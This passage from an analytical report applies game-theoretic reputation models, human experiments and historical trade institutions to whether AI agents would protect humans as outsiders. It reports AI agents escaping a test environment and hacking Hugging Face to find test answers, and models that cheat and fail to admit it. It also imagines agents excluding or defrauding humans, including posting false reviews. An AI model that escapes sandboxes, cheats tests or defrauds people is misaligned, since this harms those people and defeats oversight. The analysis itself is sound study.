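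| Fellow members seen as good | 99% | 99% |
| Outsiders seen as good | 98% | 50% |
| Dealings in which the donor helps | 99% | 89% |

An example with two groups, North and South, shows where the difference comes from. South's observer mistakenly records Ada, a member of North, as bad. Ben, also from North, then helps Ada, and North's observer approves because Ada is in good standing there. Under stern judging, helping a bad person is a bad act, so South's observer wrongly records Ben as bad too, and will do the same to the next person who helps him.

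Refusals spread the error in the same way. If someone is bad in North's record but good in South's, North approves of a member who refuses to help that person, while South disapproves. Errors aside, an observer in South using stern judging approves of a donor from North only if the two records agree about the recipient. Every disagreement about a recipient therefore becomes a disagreement about the donor, and nothing brings the records back into agreement. Eventually, South's opinion of someone from North is no better than chance.

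Simple standing stops the spread at Ben because it never counts helping as bad. South's observer therefore approves of Ben even while thinking badly of Ada. The records diverge further only when someone refuses to help a recipient whom the other group considers good. Such refusals are rare when nearly everybody is in good standing, and the refuser regains good standing with the next act of help.

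More careful observers would not solve the problem under stern judging. The result does not depend on the error rate, so cutting errors from one in a hundred to one in a thousand would still leave half the outsiders in bad standing, though the records would presumably take longer to diverge.

Simple standing treats outsiders much better, but it is stable only if

1 < b/c < 1/(1 − r).

With r at 0.8, the upper limit on b/c is 5. The limit exists because a discriminating donor sometimes refuses people whom other groups consider good and so loses standing with those groups, while a player who helps everyone does not. The lost standing matters in the share of dealings that cross group lines, so helping everyone becomes the better policy once b(1 − r) exceeds c. If b is 3 and c is 1, b(1 − r) is 0.6 and discriminating is still better. If b is 6, it is 1.2 and unconditional helpers spread. Outsiders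 may not benefit, though, because in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations unconditional helpers let defectors back in.

Stern judging has no upper limit on b/c at this value of r. With two groups, it is stable whenever b/c exceeds about 1.2, so the norm that is worse for outsiders is also stable when b is much larger than c. Nakamura and Masuda also let groups with different norms compete, with 60% of interactions taking place within groups. When b was twice c, members of stern-judging groups earned more, however many such groups there were. When b was six times c, whichever norm was already common tended to win. Stern judging also won the contest between tribes that Pacheco and colleagues simulated, but nobody in that simulation had to decide whether to help an outsider.

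The obvious remedy is a common record. Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, compared ways of sharing reputations and found favouritism when each group kept its own view, but not when the whole population shared one view or when everybody judged alone. When everybody judges alone, however, cooperation as a whole tends to decay. A common record may be harder to achieve than it looks, because even the public ERC-8004 registry has each reader choose whose feedback to include. If agents mostly relied on one list of reviewers and people on another, they would in effect be keeping separate records.

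### Disagreement inside the group

In the models described so far, all members of a group agree on how to judge the treatment of outsiders. Matsuo, Jusup and Iwasa (2014), in *The conflict of social norms may cause the collapse of cooperation*, put two opposed norms into one group. Some members regard cooperation with outsiders as betrayal, and others regard it as desirable. They named the two norms after the ways of warriors and merchants in pre-modern Japan. Either norm can sustain high cooperation when nearly everybody follows it. When both are common, their followers think badly of each other, and usually one norm eventually replaces the other. If the norms are evenly matched, a few players who never help anyone can take over.

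*Barriers to Cooperation Aid Ideological Rigidity and Threaten Societal Collapse* (Jusup, Matsuo and Iwasa, 2014), a follow-up by the same researchers, explains how the takeover works. If both sides use stern judging and a merchant helps an outsider, the warriors mark the merchant as bad and refuse to help. The merchants consider that refusal unjustified and mark the warriors as bad. A defector who refuses to help one side then looks good to the other, which helps the defector in return. Members who deal with the defector deepen the quarrel, because one side will disapprove whether they help or refuse. The society did not collapse when the merchants used simple standing, because they then did not think badly of warriors who had helped a defector.

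The follow-up places a small inner circle inside a much larger outside world, whose members return the merchants' help. Dealing with outsiders can carry an extra cost, such as a tariff. For various costs, the researchers calculated the share of starting mixtures from which the merchants would take over when competing with two kinds of warrior, one using simple standing and the other stern judging.

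| Merchants' norm | All costs low | Help itself costly | Only dealings with outsiders costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 73% | Under 1% | 36% |
| Stern judging | 46% | 62% | 38% |

These percentages come from extreme settings, with each cost close to zero or close to the benefit, and Jusup and colleagues present their results as potential rather than actual causes of social change. The last column is the relevant one for AI agents, because people reply slowly, change their minds, and may need explanations that another agent would not. If dealing with people took more effort than dealing with other agents, norms that exclude people would have an advantage, even though agents would gain from the extra trade with people.

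The model assumes that some members condemn those who help outsiders, but people may not do this very readily. Tateishi, Hashimoto and Takahashi (2021) found in *Reputation of Those Who Cooperate Beyond Group Boundaries* that students judging imagined scenarios mostly rated even-handed members at least as highly as those who favoured the group, though they preferred the latter as future group members.

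Loyalty to a smaller group can harm outsiders even when nobody condemns helping them. In *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, each player belongs to a small local group within a larger global one and can help others according to their conduct in either. A good reputation in the local group can undermine cooperation in the global group, even when global cooperation would bring greater benefits, because cooperating at one scale can mean defecting at the other. An AI agent that gave other agents priority whenever its capacity ran short might similarly earn their trust while failing its human customers.

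### Judging individuals by their group

In Masuda's model, members of a group stereotype outsiders but know one another as individuals. Kawakatsu and colleagues let players stereotype everyone, including their own group. An observer judges an act by one randomly chosen member of a group and applies the verdict to the whole group. Donors use these stereotypes in a certain proportion of their dealings and individual reputations in the rest, though looking up an individual reputation may reduce the donor's payoff.

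In this model, a population made up only of discriminators cooperates most when it relies on stereotypes alone, provided the stereotypes are more widely shared than individual reputations. Stereotypes are less accurate, but people who share them agree with one another, and disagreement reduces cooperation more than inaccuracy does.

The result changes once players can switch to helping everyone or no one. With b at 3, c at 1 and all reputations public, heavy reliance on stereotypes made universal refusal the only stable outcome. When donors judge players by their group, a player's own conduct has almost no effect on how donors treat them, so players have little reason to behave well. Stereotyping can also persist after its cause has gone. In one case, as the cost of checking individual reputations fell, players kept using stereotypes in about 85% of their dealings until that cost was roughly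 a third of c, then stopped entirely.

If AI agents came to judge humans as a group, a customer would gain little from being honest. The effect on protection could be worse, because a few fraudulent customers could put all humans in bad standing, and agents following the simple standing rule would then have an excuse for cheating any human.

Stereotypes may also be too pessimistic. In the model from Stewart and Raihani's *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* (2023), players rely on direct experience within their social circle and on stereotypes outside it. Smit and Santos (2024) write in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* that this model shows how players can come to underestimate other groups' willingness to cooperate.

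*Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent model in which stereotyping has a more favourable effect. It replaces fixed group labels with the overall reputation that a population earns by its behaviour. Without stereotyping, 25 stable combinations of norm and behaviour sustained some cooperation. As stereotyping increased, the number rose to 60, including all of the original 25. Eight of the new combinations produce nearly the maximum possible cooperation. They use the same norms as the leading eight and differ from them only in how players in bad standing treat one another.

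This does not overturn the results on exclusion. The population in Wei and colleagues' model is not divided into groups, and the only players who stereotype are rare newcomers with a different strategy, who judge established members by the population's general reputation. The model is therefore about how a cooperative population resists newcomers, and it does not address how a population that stereotypes would treat outsiders.

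### A large group and a small one

Most of these models use groups of equal size. Smit and Santos instead studied a majority of 90% and a minority of 10%, with public reputations and separate norms for dealings within and between groups. They checked every combination of norm and behaviour for stability, with b at 5 and c at 1. If the majority refused to help anyone, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a minority that refused everyone did not prevent cooperation within the majority. If all the members of either group ignored group identity, discrimination by the other group was unstable.

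They also found that a double standard need not produce unequal treatment. Some norms with different standards for dealings within and between groups still supported behaviour that ignored group membership, with high cooperation and similar payoffs for both groups. In all the norms that did best on both cooperation and equality of payoffs, however, observers judged each kind of dealing by either simple standing or stern judging.

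One of their results looks especially promising for humans, but it concerns overall cooperation, which is a poor measure of how outsiders fare. Overall cooperation remained high when observers judged dealings within groups by simple standing or stern judging and dealings between groups by image scoring, which agents could apply even to people who have no record in their system. If a 90% majority helped only its own members and the minority helped nobody, the minority would get no help, yet donors would still help in about 81% of all dealings, because 0.9 × 0.9 of dealings are between two members of the majority.

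Agents may also fail to reach a fair outcome that is stable in theory. Smit and Santos simulated 50 agents, 45 in the majority and five in the minority, that learned by trial and error over 250,000 encounters. Even with b raised to ten times c, some norms that could in theory support fair cooperation often failed to produce it. Stern judging and its close variants did well, but when help was less valuable relative to its cost, they too depended on some agents starting out by ignoring groups and helping those in good standing.

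Stern judging succeeds here, unlike in Nakamura and Masuda's model, because all of Smit and Santos' agents share one set of reputations. They therefore cannot have the disagreements that turn stern judging against outsiders.

### Where humans and AI agents differ from the models' groups

In Masuda's model, every outsider belongs to another group. Outsiders judge the groups they deal with, and they can return help or refuse to help a group that treats them badly. A group that practises perfect favouritism loses a tenth of its payoff because it misses out on help that other groups would otherwise have given.

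Suppose instead that the outsiders are humans who can give a group of agents nothing in return. Let b be 3, c be 1 and r be 0.9 again. Agents that help everyone earn 0.9 × 2 from dealings with one another and lose 0.1 × 1 by helping humans, which leaves 1.7. Agents that exclude humans earn 1.8. Exclusion therefore raises the group's payoff by 0.1, whereas it lowered it by 0.2 in the original model.

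Each agent could still have a reason to follow a norm protecting humans. An agent that refused to help a human in good standing would save 1, but if the other agents treated this like a refusal to help another agent, it would lose 3 × 0.9, or 2.7, in later help. Other agents impose the whole penalty, so it doesn't depend on what humans can do. As a group, though, the agents would have no reason to keep the norm. A group in Masuda's model that stopped policing its members would lose the help of other groups, whereas these agents would gain by no longer having to help humans.

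People now pay for much of what agents do, own the computers agents run on and can switch them off, so the assumption that humans can give nothing in return is false at present. Humans are more like the large outside world in Jusup and colleagues' model, where a small inner circle loses a good deal by shunning outsiders. The symmetrical models may therefore understate what agents would lose by excluding people today. They may also overstate what agents would lose if they later came to depend mainly on one another.

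Records are also unequal between agents and humans. Each group in Nakamura and Masuda's model keeps a complete record of everyone, and its members act on it whenever they are donors. People record how agents treat them, in reviews and court files for example, but those records affect an agent only if it needs something from people who read them, or if other agents read them. Agents may have no record of a human bystander, a case the model leaves out.

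The dividing line may also not run between humans and agents. Most of the reputation models put each player in only one group, but an agent may act for a particular person, run on one company's platform and use another company's AI model. Agents might count only the treatment of their own platform's customers, human or not. Some humans would then be insiders, and the outsiders would include many agents as well as the café's owner, a bystander with no connection to the platform.

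Shared models could again change who counts as an outsider. Nakamura and Masuda's observers make their mistakes independently, so their records come to disagree. Agents on rival platforms that run the same underlying model would probably misjudge many of the same cases, while people would misjudge different ones. The agents' records would then agree more than the theory predicts. Under stern judging, agents on competing platforms could end up thinking well of one another and about as badly of humans as North and South thought of each other.

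## What experiments with people show about reputation across group lines

Masuda's calculations show that a group can maintain either norms that exclude outsiders or norms that protect them, but not which kind people tend to follow. Psychologists have studied this by giving volunteers a little money, sorting them into groups, and varying who receives the money and who finds out about it.

### Two accounts of in-group favouritism

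People are usually a little more generous to members of their own group than to outsiders, even when an experimenter has only just made up the groups. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues attribute this to reputation in their theory of bounded generalized reciprocity. As Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) summarize the theory in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, people trust members of their own group to cooperate and expect the group to return their help, though not necessarily through the members they helped, so they want the group to think of them as cooperative.

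Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2010) infer in *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism* that someone who is kind to outsiders, or is kind when only outsiders are watching, does not earn help from the group. If that is right, the weight w that the group's norm gives outsiders is zero.

Romano, Balliet and Wu (2017), in *Unbounded indirect reciprocity*, propose instead that people look after their reputation with anyone they may have to deal with later. On this view, people's behavior depends on whether a future partner from any group will see it or hear gossip about it.

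An older explanation, social identity theory, does not involve reputation. According to this theory, people see their group as part of who they are, so favouring it makes them feel better about themselves.

### Hiding who belongs to which group

The main evidence for Yamagishi's theory comes from minimal groups, which experimenters create on a trivial basis, such as whether people prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Members never meet as a group. In 2008 Yamagishi and Mifune had people in such groups play the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. Dictators always knew the recipient's group, but the recipient knew the dictator's group in only one of the two conditions.

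Dictators favoured fellow members only when both players knew that they shared a group. Loyalty alone can't easily explain this, because a loyal dictator could have favoured a fellow member whether or not the recipient knew. According to *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, members expect more from one another, so a mean dictator is less likely to get a bad reputation in the group if the recipient doesn't know that they both belong to it. Mifune and colleagues list several other experiments with the same pattern, most using the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to help the other at a cost to themselves.

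They then tried to bring the favouritism back by making dictators feel watched. In their first experiment, 84 students at Hokkaido University divided 900 yen, then about $8, with a recipient who did not know their group. The students' computers displayed a drawing of eyes from a crime-prevention poster. Of the students paired with a fellow member, 64% split the money equally, compared with 43% of those paired with an outsider. A second experiment, with 142 students, compared drawings of eyes with a picture of a green field. Students favoured members only when shown the eyes, which increased the proportion of fair offers to members but had no detectable effect on offers to outsiders.

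The result fits the theory, but the evidence is thin. Both samples were small, and the key differences were barely statistically significant. Other researchers have sometimes failed to reproduce the more general finding that pictures of eyes make people generous. Mifune and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know who the students imagined was watching. It may have been fellow members or just anybody. Either way, the students behaved as if the watcher would not mind how they treated an outsider.

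Hiding group membership may also matter less outside the laboratory. In an earlier study that Mifune and colleagues cite, hiding it made no difference in real groups whose members dealt with one another face to face.

### How large the favouritism is

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled the results of many such experiments. It measured favouritism by d, the difference between average cooperation with members of a person's own group and with outsiders, divided by the standard deviation. Overall, d was 0.32, a modest difference. If one randomly chosen person deals with a member of their own group and another deals with an outsider, the first will be more cooperative about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no favouritism.

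The pooled results support Yamagishi's theory on several points. Favouritism was weaker, at 0.19, in situations such as the dictator game, where the recipient can do nothing in return. It was stronger, at 0.42, when each player's result depended on what the others did. It was also stronger when both players knew each other's group than when only one knew the other's.

Balliet and colleagues also found that the gap came from extra generosity towards members rather than hostility towards outsiders. This is only partly reassuring, because members in Masuda's model can exclude outsiders without disliking them.

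### Reputation among people who will meet again

Romano and colleagues object that most of these games were one-off encounters, so participants had no reason to care what outsiders thought of them. Telling players each other's group may also have made them think more about group identity, which would make the two explanations hard to separate.

They therefore ran five online experiments in which participants expected further dealings. In the first four, participants estimated the number of dots in pictures and were then told, falsely, that they belonged to a group of "overestimators". The fifth used Republicans and Democrats, and took place the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Participants had 100 lottery tickets to keep or share with partners who were in fact fictitious. In the public goods game, players contributed tickets to a pool, which grew by half and was then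 split equally among them.

| Participants | Groups | Game | How word could reach a later partner | Tickets given if it could | Tickets given if it could not | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 619 | Dot estimators | Dictator | Later partners saw the choice | 34.6 | 28.0 | 0.30 |
| 607 | Dot estimators | Public goods | Later partners saw the choice | 50.9 | 45.1 | 0.20 |
| 613 | Dot estimators | Dictator | Gossip from the recipient | 38.5 | 31.7 | 0.28 |
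| 360 | Dot estimators | Prisoner's dilemma | Gossip from the partner | 43.6 | 32.1 | 0.38 |
| 615 | Republicans and Democrats | Prisoner's dilemma | Gossip from the partner | 45.4 | 40.7 | 0.16 |

Participants gave more in every experiment when their reputation was at stake (the pooled effect size was d = 0.26). The increase was about as large across group lines as within the group, whereas bounded generalized reciprocity predicts an increase only within the group. Depending on the experiment, the data were roughly 7 to 50 times as likely if group membership made no difference to the effect of reputation as if it did.

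Republicans and Democrats still favoured their own side, giving it an average of 45.8 tickets and the other side 40.1, and the gap was no wider when word could spread. Social identity theory did not explain the favouritism any better. In two of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that they shared 95% of their lifestyle habits with their group, and told others 45%. Those told 95% identified more strongly with the group but did not favour it more.

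The two sets of experiments are compatible if people assume by default that their own group is the audience that matters. A dictator who knows only the recipient's group would then behave as Yamagishi predicts. But once people learn that an outsider will hear about them and deal with them later, they take that into account.

### Outsiders as victims, members as the audience

None of these experiments covers the case where the victim is an outsider and the audience is made up of in-group members, which is the case most like an agent cheating a human while other agents watch. In Romano and colleagues' third experiment, the later partner could come from either group, but the recipient was always an in-group member. In the fourth and fifth, the person who heard the gossip came from the same group as the person gossiping. The first two experiments varied the recipient's group but did not separately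 vary the audience's.

The experiments show that people look after their reputation among outsiders who can later reward or refuse them. An AI agent that depends on human customers might similarly treat one customer well because others will hear about it. But the experiments only recorded how people acted when they might be judged, so they don't show whether group members think less of a fellow member who is mean to outsiders.

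Asking people to respond to someone else's record gives more direct evidence about reputation norms, but that evidence is unsettled even within a single group. Simple standing and stern judging both require people to consider the recipient's standing when they judge a refusal. Tateishi and Imada describe earlier findings on whether people do this as mixed, and they examine whether group membership helps explain the disagreement.

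### Bots as the outsiders

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, tested how people judge someone's treatment of outsiders, with bots as the outsiders. The bots were simple programs represented by a picture of a robot. This reverses the report's question, since humans are the judges and the treatment of machines is what may or may not count.

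The first experiment put 2,192 Americans into networks of two people and two bots. Each player repeatedly chose how many of ten tokens to give a neighbour, after seeing how much that neighbour had just given someone else. Tokens doubled in value when given away. The bots copied the amount they had seen their neighbour give. People in half the networks knew which players were bots, while the researchers told the rest that everyone was human.

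People who knew about the bots gave about half a token less per round. The reduction came from those whose neighbour was a bot, who tended to think the bot deserved help less. Knowing that a bot would judge them didn't change how much people gave, and they reported caring about their reputation as much as people who believed they were among humans.

In the second experiment, which separated giving from judging, each of 1,985 participants made 16 one-off decisions about whether to give away a token. When the decision was private, the odds of giving to a bot were about an eighth of the odds of giving to a person. When an observer would learn of the decision and could repay it, the odds of giving to a person about tripled, and the odds of giving to a bot rose about fivefold. Participants evidently expected observers to take some notice of how they treated a bot.

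In half the decisions, participants learned whether another player had helped or refused a third party, then chose whether to help that player. They did take this into account. The table gives the percentage who helped.

| Whom participants could help | Third party was a person | Third party was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| A person who had helped | 68% | 63% |
| A person who had refused | 16% | 22% |
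| *Difference* | *52 points* | *41 points* |
| A bot that had helped | 43% | 43% |
| A bot that had refused | 12% | 11% |
| *Difference* | *31 points* | *32 points* |

Harrell and Traeger emphasize that people earned less credit for helping bots and less blame for refusing them, but most of the effect remained. Refusing a person rather than helping one reduced a player's chance of receiving help by 52 points, and refusing a bot reduced it by 41 points. On this measure, w is 41/52, or about 0.8. When the player being judged was a bot, it made practically no difference whether the third party was a person or another bot.

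In the earlier example of an agent tempted to exploit someone, a w above one third deterred it. Agents that counted humans as much as these participants counted bots would have a w well above that. However, reports may never arrive in the example, while participants in the experiment always received an accurate one.

The two experiments together illustrate that how someone treats a bot can affect their reputation even when people think bots matter less morally. Participants thought bots less deserving of help, but still held it against someone who had refused to help one. They may have taken the refusal as a sign of how that person would treat the participants themselves.

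Such an inference would have some basis. Harrell and Traeger's *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), with 4,171 participants, found that people's dealings with a bot affected how they then treated other people.

How much someone's treatment of bots affects their reputation also seems to depend on what observers believe other people think. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* describes experiments in which some participants could punish players who had refused to share, and others decided whom to trust with money. In Harrell and Traeger's summary, participants were less willing to punish someone for refusing to share with a bot than with a person, and sharing or punishing earned less trust when bots were involved. This was largely because participants were unsure whether others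 thought people ought to help bots. Telling them how far others agreed could narrow the gap.

The same might happen among AI agents. Each agent might be willing to avoid a partner that cheats humans, but do nothing because it expects the others not to care. If agents could see others following a published standard, that might raise w without changing what any of them values.

### From people to AI agents

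Bots are imperfect stand-ins for humans in this comparison. Harrell and Traeger did not tell participants what would happen to tokens given to a bot, so some may have thought the money would be wasted. Earlier studies suggest that this can't fully explain why people give bots less, because people are also less generous to bots whose earnings go to a person. But an agent would not doubt that a human could use money, so in that respect the experiment may understate how much agents would count the treatment of humans.

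The freedom to choose partners could work against humans. Harrell and Traeger kept their networks fixed, but they suggest that people who could choose their partners might separate themselves from bots, building a reputation by helping only humans and rewarding others who did the same. Agents with that freedom could likewise favor each other and exclude humans.

The minimal-group experiments resemble the case of humans among agents even less. People who overestimate the number of dots have the same needs as people who underestimate it, and the two groups have no history of conflict. Mifune and colleagues accept that such groups are a poor guide to how people respond to past disputes or competition over scarce resources. Humans and agents differ in speed, in what they need and in what they can offer each other, so the line between them is not arbitrary. The division between Republicans and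 Democrats is also real, and reputation had its smallest effect in the experiment with those groups, though the difference from the other four experiments could be due to chance.

Yamagishi's theory also depends on habits that people evolved over a long history of living in groups. AI agents have no such history, but they may have picked up some of the same habits from human writing. Researchers have run the minimal-group test on agents to find out.

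Apart from the bots, the outsiders in these experiments were fellow humans, or participants believed they were. Romano and colleagues, whose participants expected further dealings, think reputation can promote cooperation across group lines only when people understand that they will depend on members of both groups in future. Even under this more hopeful theory, reputation would do little to protect people whom agents no longer need, unless other agents hear of the mistreatment and hold it against the offender.

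The stakes were also tiny. In two of the experiments, each ticket carried a 0.01% chance of winning $2, so a participant's full 100 tickets were worth 2 cents on average. Mild disapproval can easily outweigh a gain that small. An agent tempted by a fraud worth thousands of dollars would need a far stronger reason to hold back, and experiments with such low stakes are weak evidence about whether the risk of a reputation for cheating humans would be enough.

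## When a group punishes its own members for harming outsiders

Human groups sometimes fine, shun or expel a member who has cheated an outsider. Masuda's full-cooperation outcome depends on such in-group policing. Political scientists and economic historians have studied how it works in real communities.

### Leaving offenders to their own side

James Fearon and David Laitin set out the standard account in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996). They wanted to explain why ethnic groups that live side by side are usually at peace, even though their members must often quarrel. Their model has two groups of equal size, whose members meet at random and can cooperate or cheat.

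1. Members of a group know one another and hear how each of them has behaved.
2. Outsiders cannot tell them apart. Someone who has been cheated knows which group the culprit came from, but not which member it was.
3. The victim's group therefore cannot single out the culprit. It can punish everyone in the other group or nobody.
4. The culprit's own group can punish the culprit alone.
5. Both groups gain from dealing with each other, so both lose if one offence puts an end to it.
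6. Victims can therefore let an offence pass and go on cooperating, provided they expect the culprit's group to deal with it.

Everyone has a reason to comply. Members who shun a culprit give up nothing to help and keep their good standing, as they would under simple standing. A victim who took revenge on an innocent member of the other group would commit a new offence, which the victim's own group would punish.

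The model has a second equilibrium, which Fearon and Laitin call a spiral. In a spiral, the victim's whole group stops cooperating with the culprit's group for a time, and people behave well because they expect any small dispute to spread. Fearon and Laitin found real examples of both equilibria.

A simplified calculation shows when each threat is strong enough. Suppose a member gains v from each cooperative dealing, a share r of dealings take place inside the group, and a punishment lasts for T dealings. Cheating an outsider brings in g, and the culprit's group finds out who did it with probability k. In-group policing deters cheating if

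k × r × T × v > g,

and fear of a spiral deters it if

(1 − r) × T × v > g.

Suppose v is 2, T is 10, g is 3 and k is 0.8. If nine in ten dealings are internal, a member who cheats an outsider loses 14.4 on average under in-group policing but only 2 in a spiral, which is less than the gain of 3. If one in ten is internal, the member loses 1.6 under in-group policing and 18 in a spiral, so only the spiral deters cheating.

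Spirals also work badly when accidents happen. If members of the two groups have 1,000 dealings with each other a day and one in a thousand goes wrong, there is a 63% chance of at least one apparent offence on any given day, so the groups would hardly ever be on good terms. In-group policing confines the damage to the culprit.

AI agents that dealt mostly with one another would have a high r, which would give them a powerful way to discipline any agent that cheated a human. But with a high r they would also lose little by excluding outsiders altogether, as Masuda's payoffs showed. They would still need a reason to discipline one another on a human's behalf. In Fearon and Laitin's model, that reason is the value of good relations with the other group. If one group stopped punishing its own members, the other could no longer expect culprits to be punished and would have little reason to keep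 overlooking offences.

### Towns that answered for their merchants

Medieval towns turned that expectation into an explicit threat. No court in late medieval Europe could effectively settle disputes between merchants from different places. Local elites controlled the town courts, so someone who sold wool on credit to a foreigner could hardly count on justice in the buyer's home town. The economic historian Avner Greif argues in *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* that strangers could trade anyway because of a "community responsibility system", under which any merchant of a town could be liable for a fellow townsman's debt to outsiders.

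Suppose a merchant from Lucca bought wool worth 50 pounds in London and went home without paying. The seller would complain to a London court, which would ask the authorities in Lucca to make the debtor pay. If they refused, the London court could seize the goods of any merchant from Lucca in the city. If Lucchese merchants had 400 pounds' worth of goods in London, Lucca's judges would do better to collect the 50 pounds from the debtor, even if they cared nothing for the seller. A royal charter from the early 1130s gave Londoners a similar power, allowing them to take security for an unpaid debt from the debtor's borough, village or county.

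According to *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, merchant communes disciplined members who cheated in other towns because they worried about their collective reputation. The system in effect combined Fearon and Laitin's two equilibria. The threat of having all its merchants' goods seized gave a town a reason to police them, and if the policing worked, nobody had to carry out the threat.

The threat worked only if people knew where a merchant came from, so the communes also created ways for merchants nobody recognised to prove who they were. More generally, Greif (1997) argues in *On the Social Foundations and Historical Development of Institutions* that how far trade between strangers can extend depends partly on common knowledge of who belongs to which community.

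Greif dates the move towards individual responsibility to the late thirteenth century and thinks collective responsibility undermined itself. It encouraged trade, which brought more and larger towns and more people who could pass as citizens of somewhere else. Merchants with valuable goods abroad also had the most to lose from other people's debts. In England, the Statute of Westminster of 1275 forbade seizing an English merchant's goods for a debt the merchant neither owed nor had guaranteed. Later statutes gave creditors a way to pursue the debtor through royal officials.

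Historians disagree about how much collective liability achieved. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2012), Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argue that public authorities, not the merchants' own communities, enforced contracts at the fairs, which were among the most important markets of the period. If they are right, collective liability is a weaker precedent for groups with no authority above them.

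### A coalition that protected only its members

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, had a different kind of reputation system. Their letters survive from the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. A merchant who shipped goods to a distant port needed an agent there to sell them, and the agent could easily lie about the price. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989) argues that the traders solved this by forming a coalition whose members hired one another as agents and never again employed an agent who had cheated any of them. When word spread in about 1055 that an agent in Jerusalem had embezzled a member's money, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using that agent.

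Members spread the news by letter, and the agent stood to lose work from members. Under this arrangement, a trader faced no penalty for cheating someone outside the coalition. This doesn't show that traders cheated outsiders, who could go to court and could refuse to deal with them again. But the coalition would have protected its members just as well if the weight w it gave to an outsider's loss had been zero. The same would be largely true of AI agents that shared reviews only among themselves and only about one another.

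By Greif's account, the Maghribi coalition ended when Egypt's rulers forced its members out of long-distance trade in the twelfth century, not because it collapsed from within. The Maghribis then merged into other Jewish communities.

Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this case as well. Greif's reply, *The Maghribi traders*, quotes them as holding that the Maghribis combined reputation with legal sanctions, much as European merchants did. Greif answers that the earlier work had always noted the Maghribis' use of courts. Both sides accept that reputation played some part, but they disagree about how far it could have kept agents honest without the law. Most of the evidence comes from surviving letters, which won't record every threat a merchant had in mind.

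### Fish that choose their cleaners

Outsiders can sometimes give a group's members a reason to treat them well, even when the group doesn't police its members. The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, its clients. It prefers to eat the protective mucus on their skin, which harms them. Bshary and Grutter let bream watch one cleaner working cooperatively on another client, and a second cleaner whose conduct they couldn't judge. The bream then spent more time near the cooperative cleaner, as the blog post *Trust in Fish* (2006) recounts. In another part of the experiment, trained cleaners learned to feed more cooperatively when their conduct affected their access to a bystander.

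Grutter said in a 2006 University of Queensland release that the cleaners' reward for cooperating was a better reputation rather than a direct return from the client. The clients watching judge the cleaner out of self-interest, because they could be bitten next. Cleaners need not think badly of one another for biting. Clients can easily observe a cleaner's behavior because it can have more than 2,000 interactions a day, often in front of other clients. A person who reads other customers' reviews before hiring an agent is doing something similar.

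The clients can still be misled. Some cleaners that habitually bite larger clients leave the smaller local ones alone, so a bystander that had seen them only with small clients would wrongly conclude that they don't bite.

Cleaner wrasse that work in pairs show something closer to in-group policing. Practical Fishkeeping's *Pairs of Cleaner wrasse provide better service* describes research in which males regularly chased a female partner that had taken a bite of the client's mucus. The females behaved much more cooperatively than the males, and clients seemed to prefer stations with a pair. If the female's bite drives a client away, the male loses the parasites he would have eaten, which is reason enough for him to punish her regardless of what happens to the client.

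### What outsiders need

In the medieval towns and at the cleaners' station, outsiders can withhold something from the whole group, and they can tell which group an offender belongs to. Let W be what the group would lose if outsiders withdrew from all its members, i the chance that they trace an offence to the right group, and P the cost of policing, including any gains from exploitation that the group gives up. A group that considers only its own interests will police its members if

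i × W > P.

Neither i nor W depends on how members feel about outsiders. If W is 100, i is 0.5 and P is 5, the group expects to lose 50 by letting offences go unpunished, so it does much better to prevent them. If victims can trace only one offence in 50, the expected loss falls to 2, which is less than P, and policing is no longer worthwhile.

The group could be the AI agents that run the same model, those built on one developer's models, or all AI agents.

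| Group that people hold responsible | Can a victim tell who belongs to it? | What people can withhold | Who could discipline its members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running one model | Only if someone discloses the model | Use of that model | Its developer, or operators who switch to another |
| Agents built on one developer's models | Only if someone discloses the developer | Subscriptions, contracts, permission to operate | The developer |
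| All AI agents | Yes, unless the agent passes for a person | Trade with agents, computing power, legal permission | No single body |

An AI developer most resembles a medieval town because it has a reputation to protect, customers who can leave, and the power to retrain or withdraw an offending model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. News reports attributed the incident to OpenAI, and hardly anybody would have known or cared which of the agents did it.

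Some evidence suggests that a developer is a fair target. CyberScoop reported on research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability. The researchers thought that training and alignment methods were to blame, and developers largely control these. The models failed to acknowledge cheating, and fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them. Victims will therefore need evidence from sources other than the agent.

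Holding all agents responsible would give each party involved too small a stake to have much reason to act. Suppose a scandal would cost AI developers 100 in total, and one developer with a fifth of the market could prevent it for 30. The industry would gain 70, but that developer would spend 30 to save 20. A medieval town had the same problem with debts, but its court could make the debtor pay.

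The café owner from the earlier example may not know which agent wrote the false reviews, and is even less likely to know which model the agent runs on. A developer might be able to match the reviews to its own logs, but the owner would first have to guess which developer to ask.

### Reputations of models and developers

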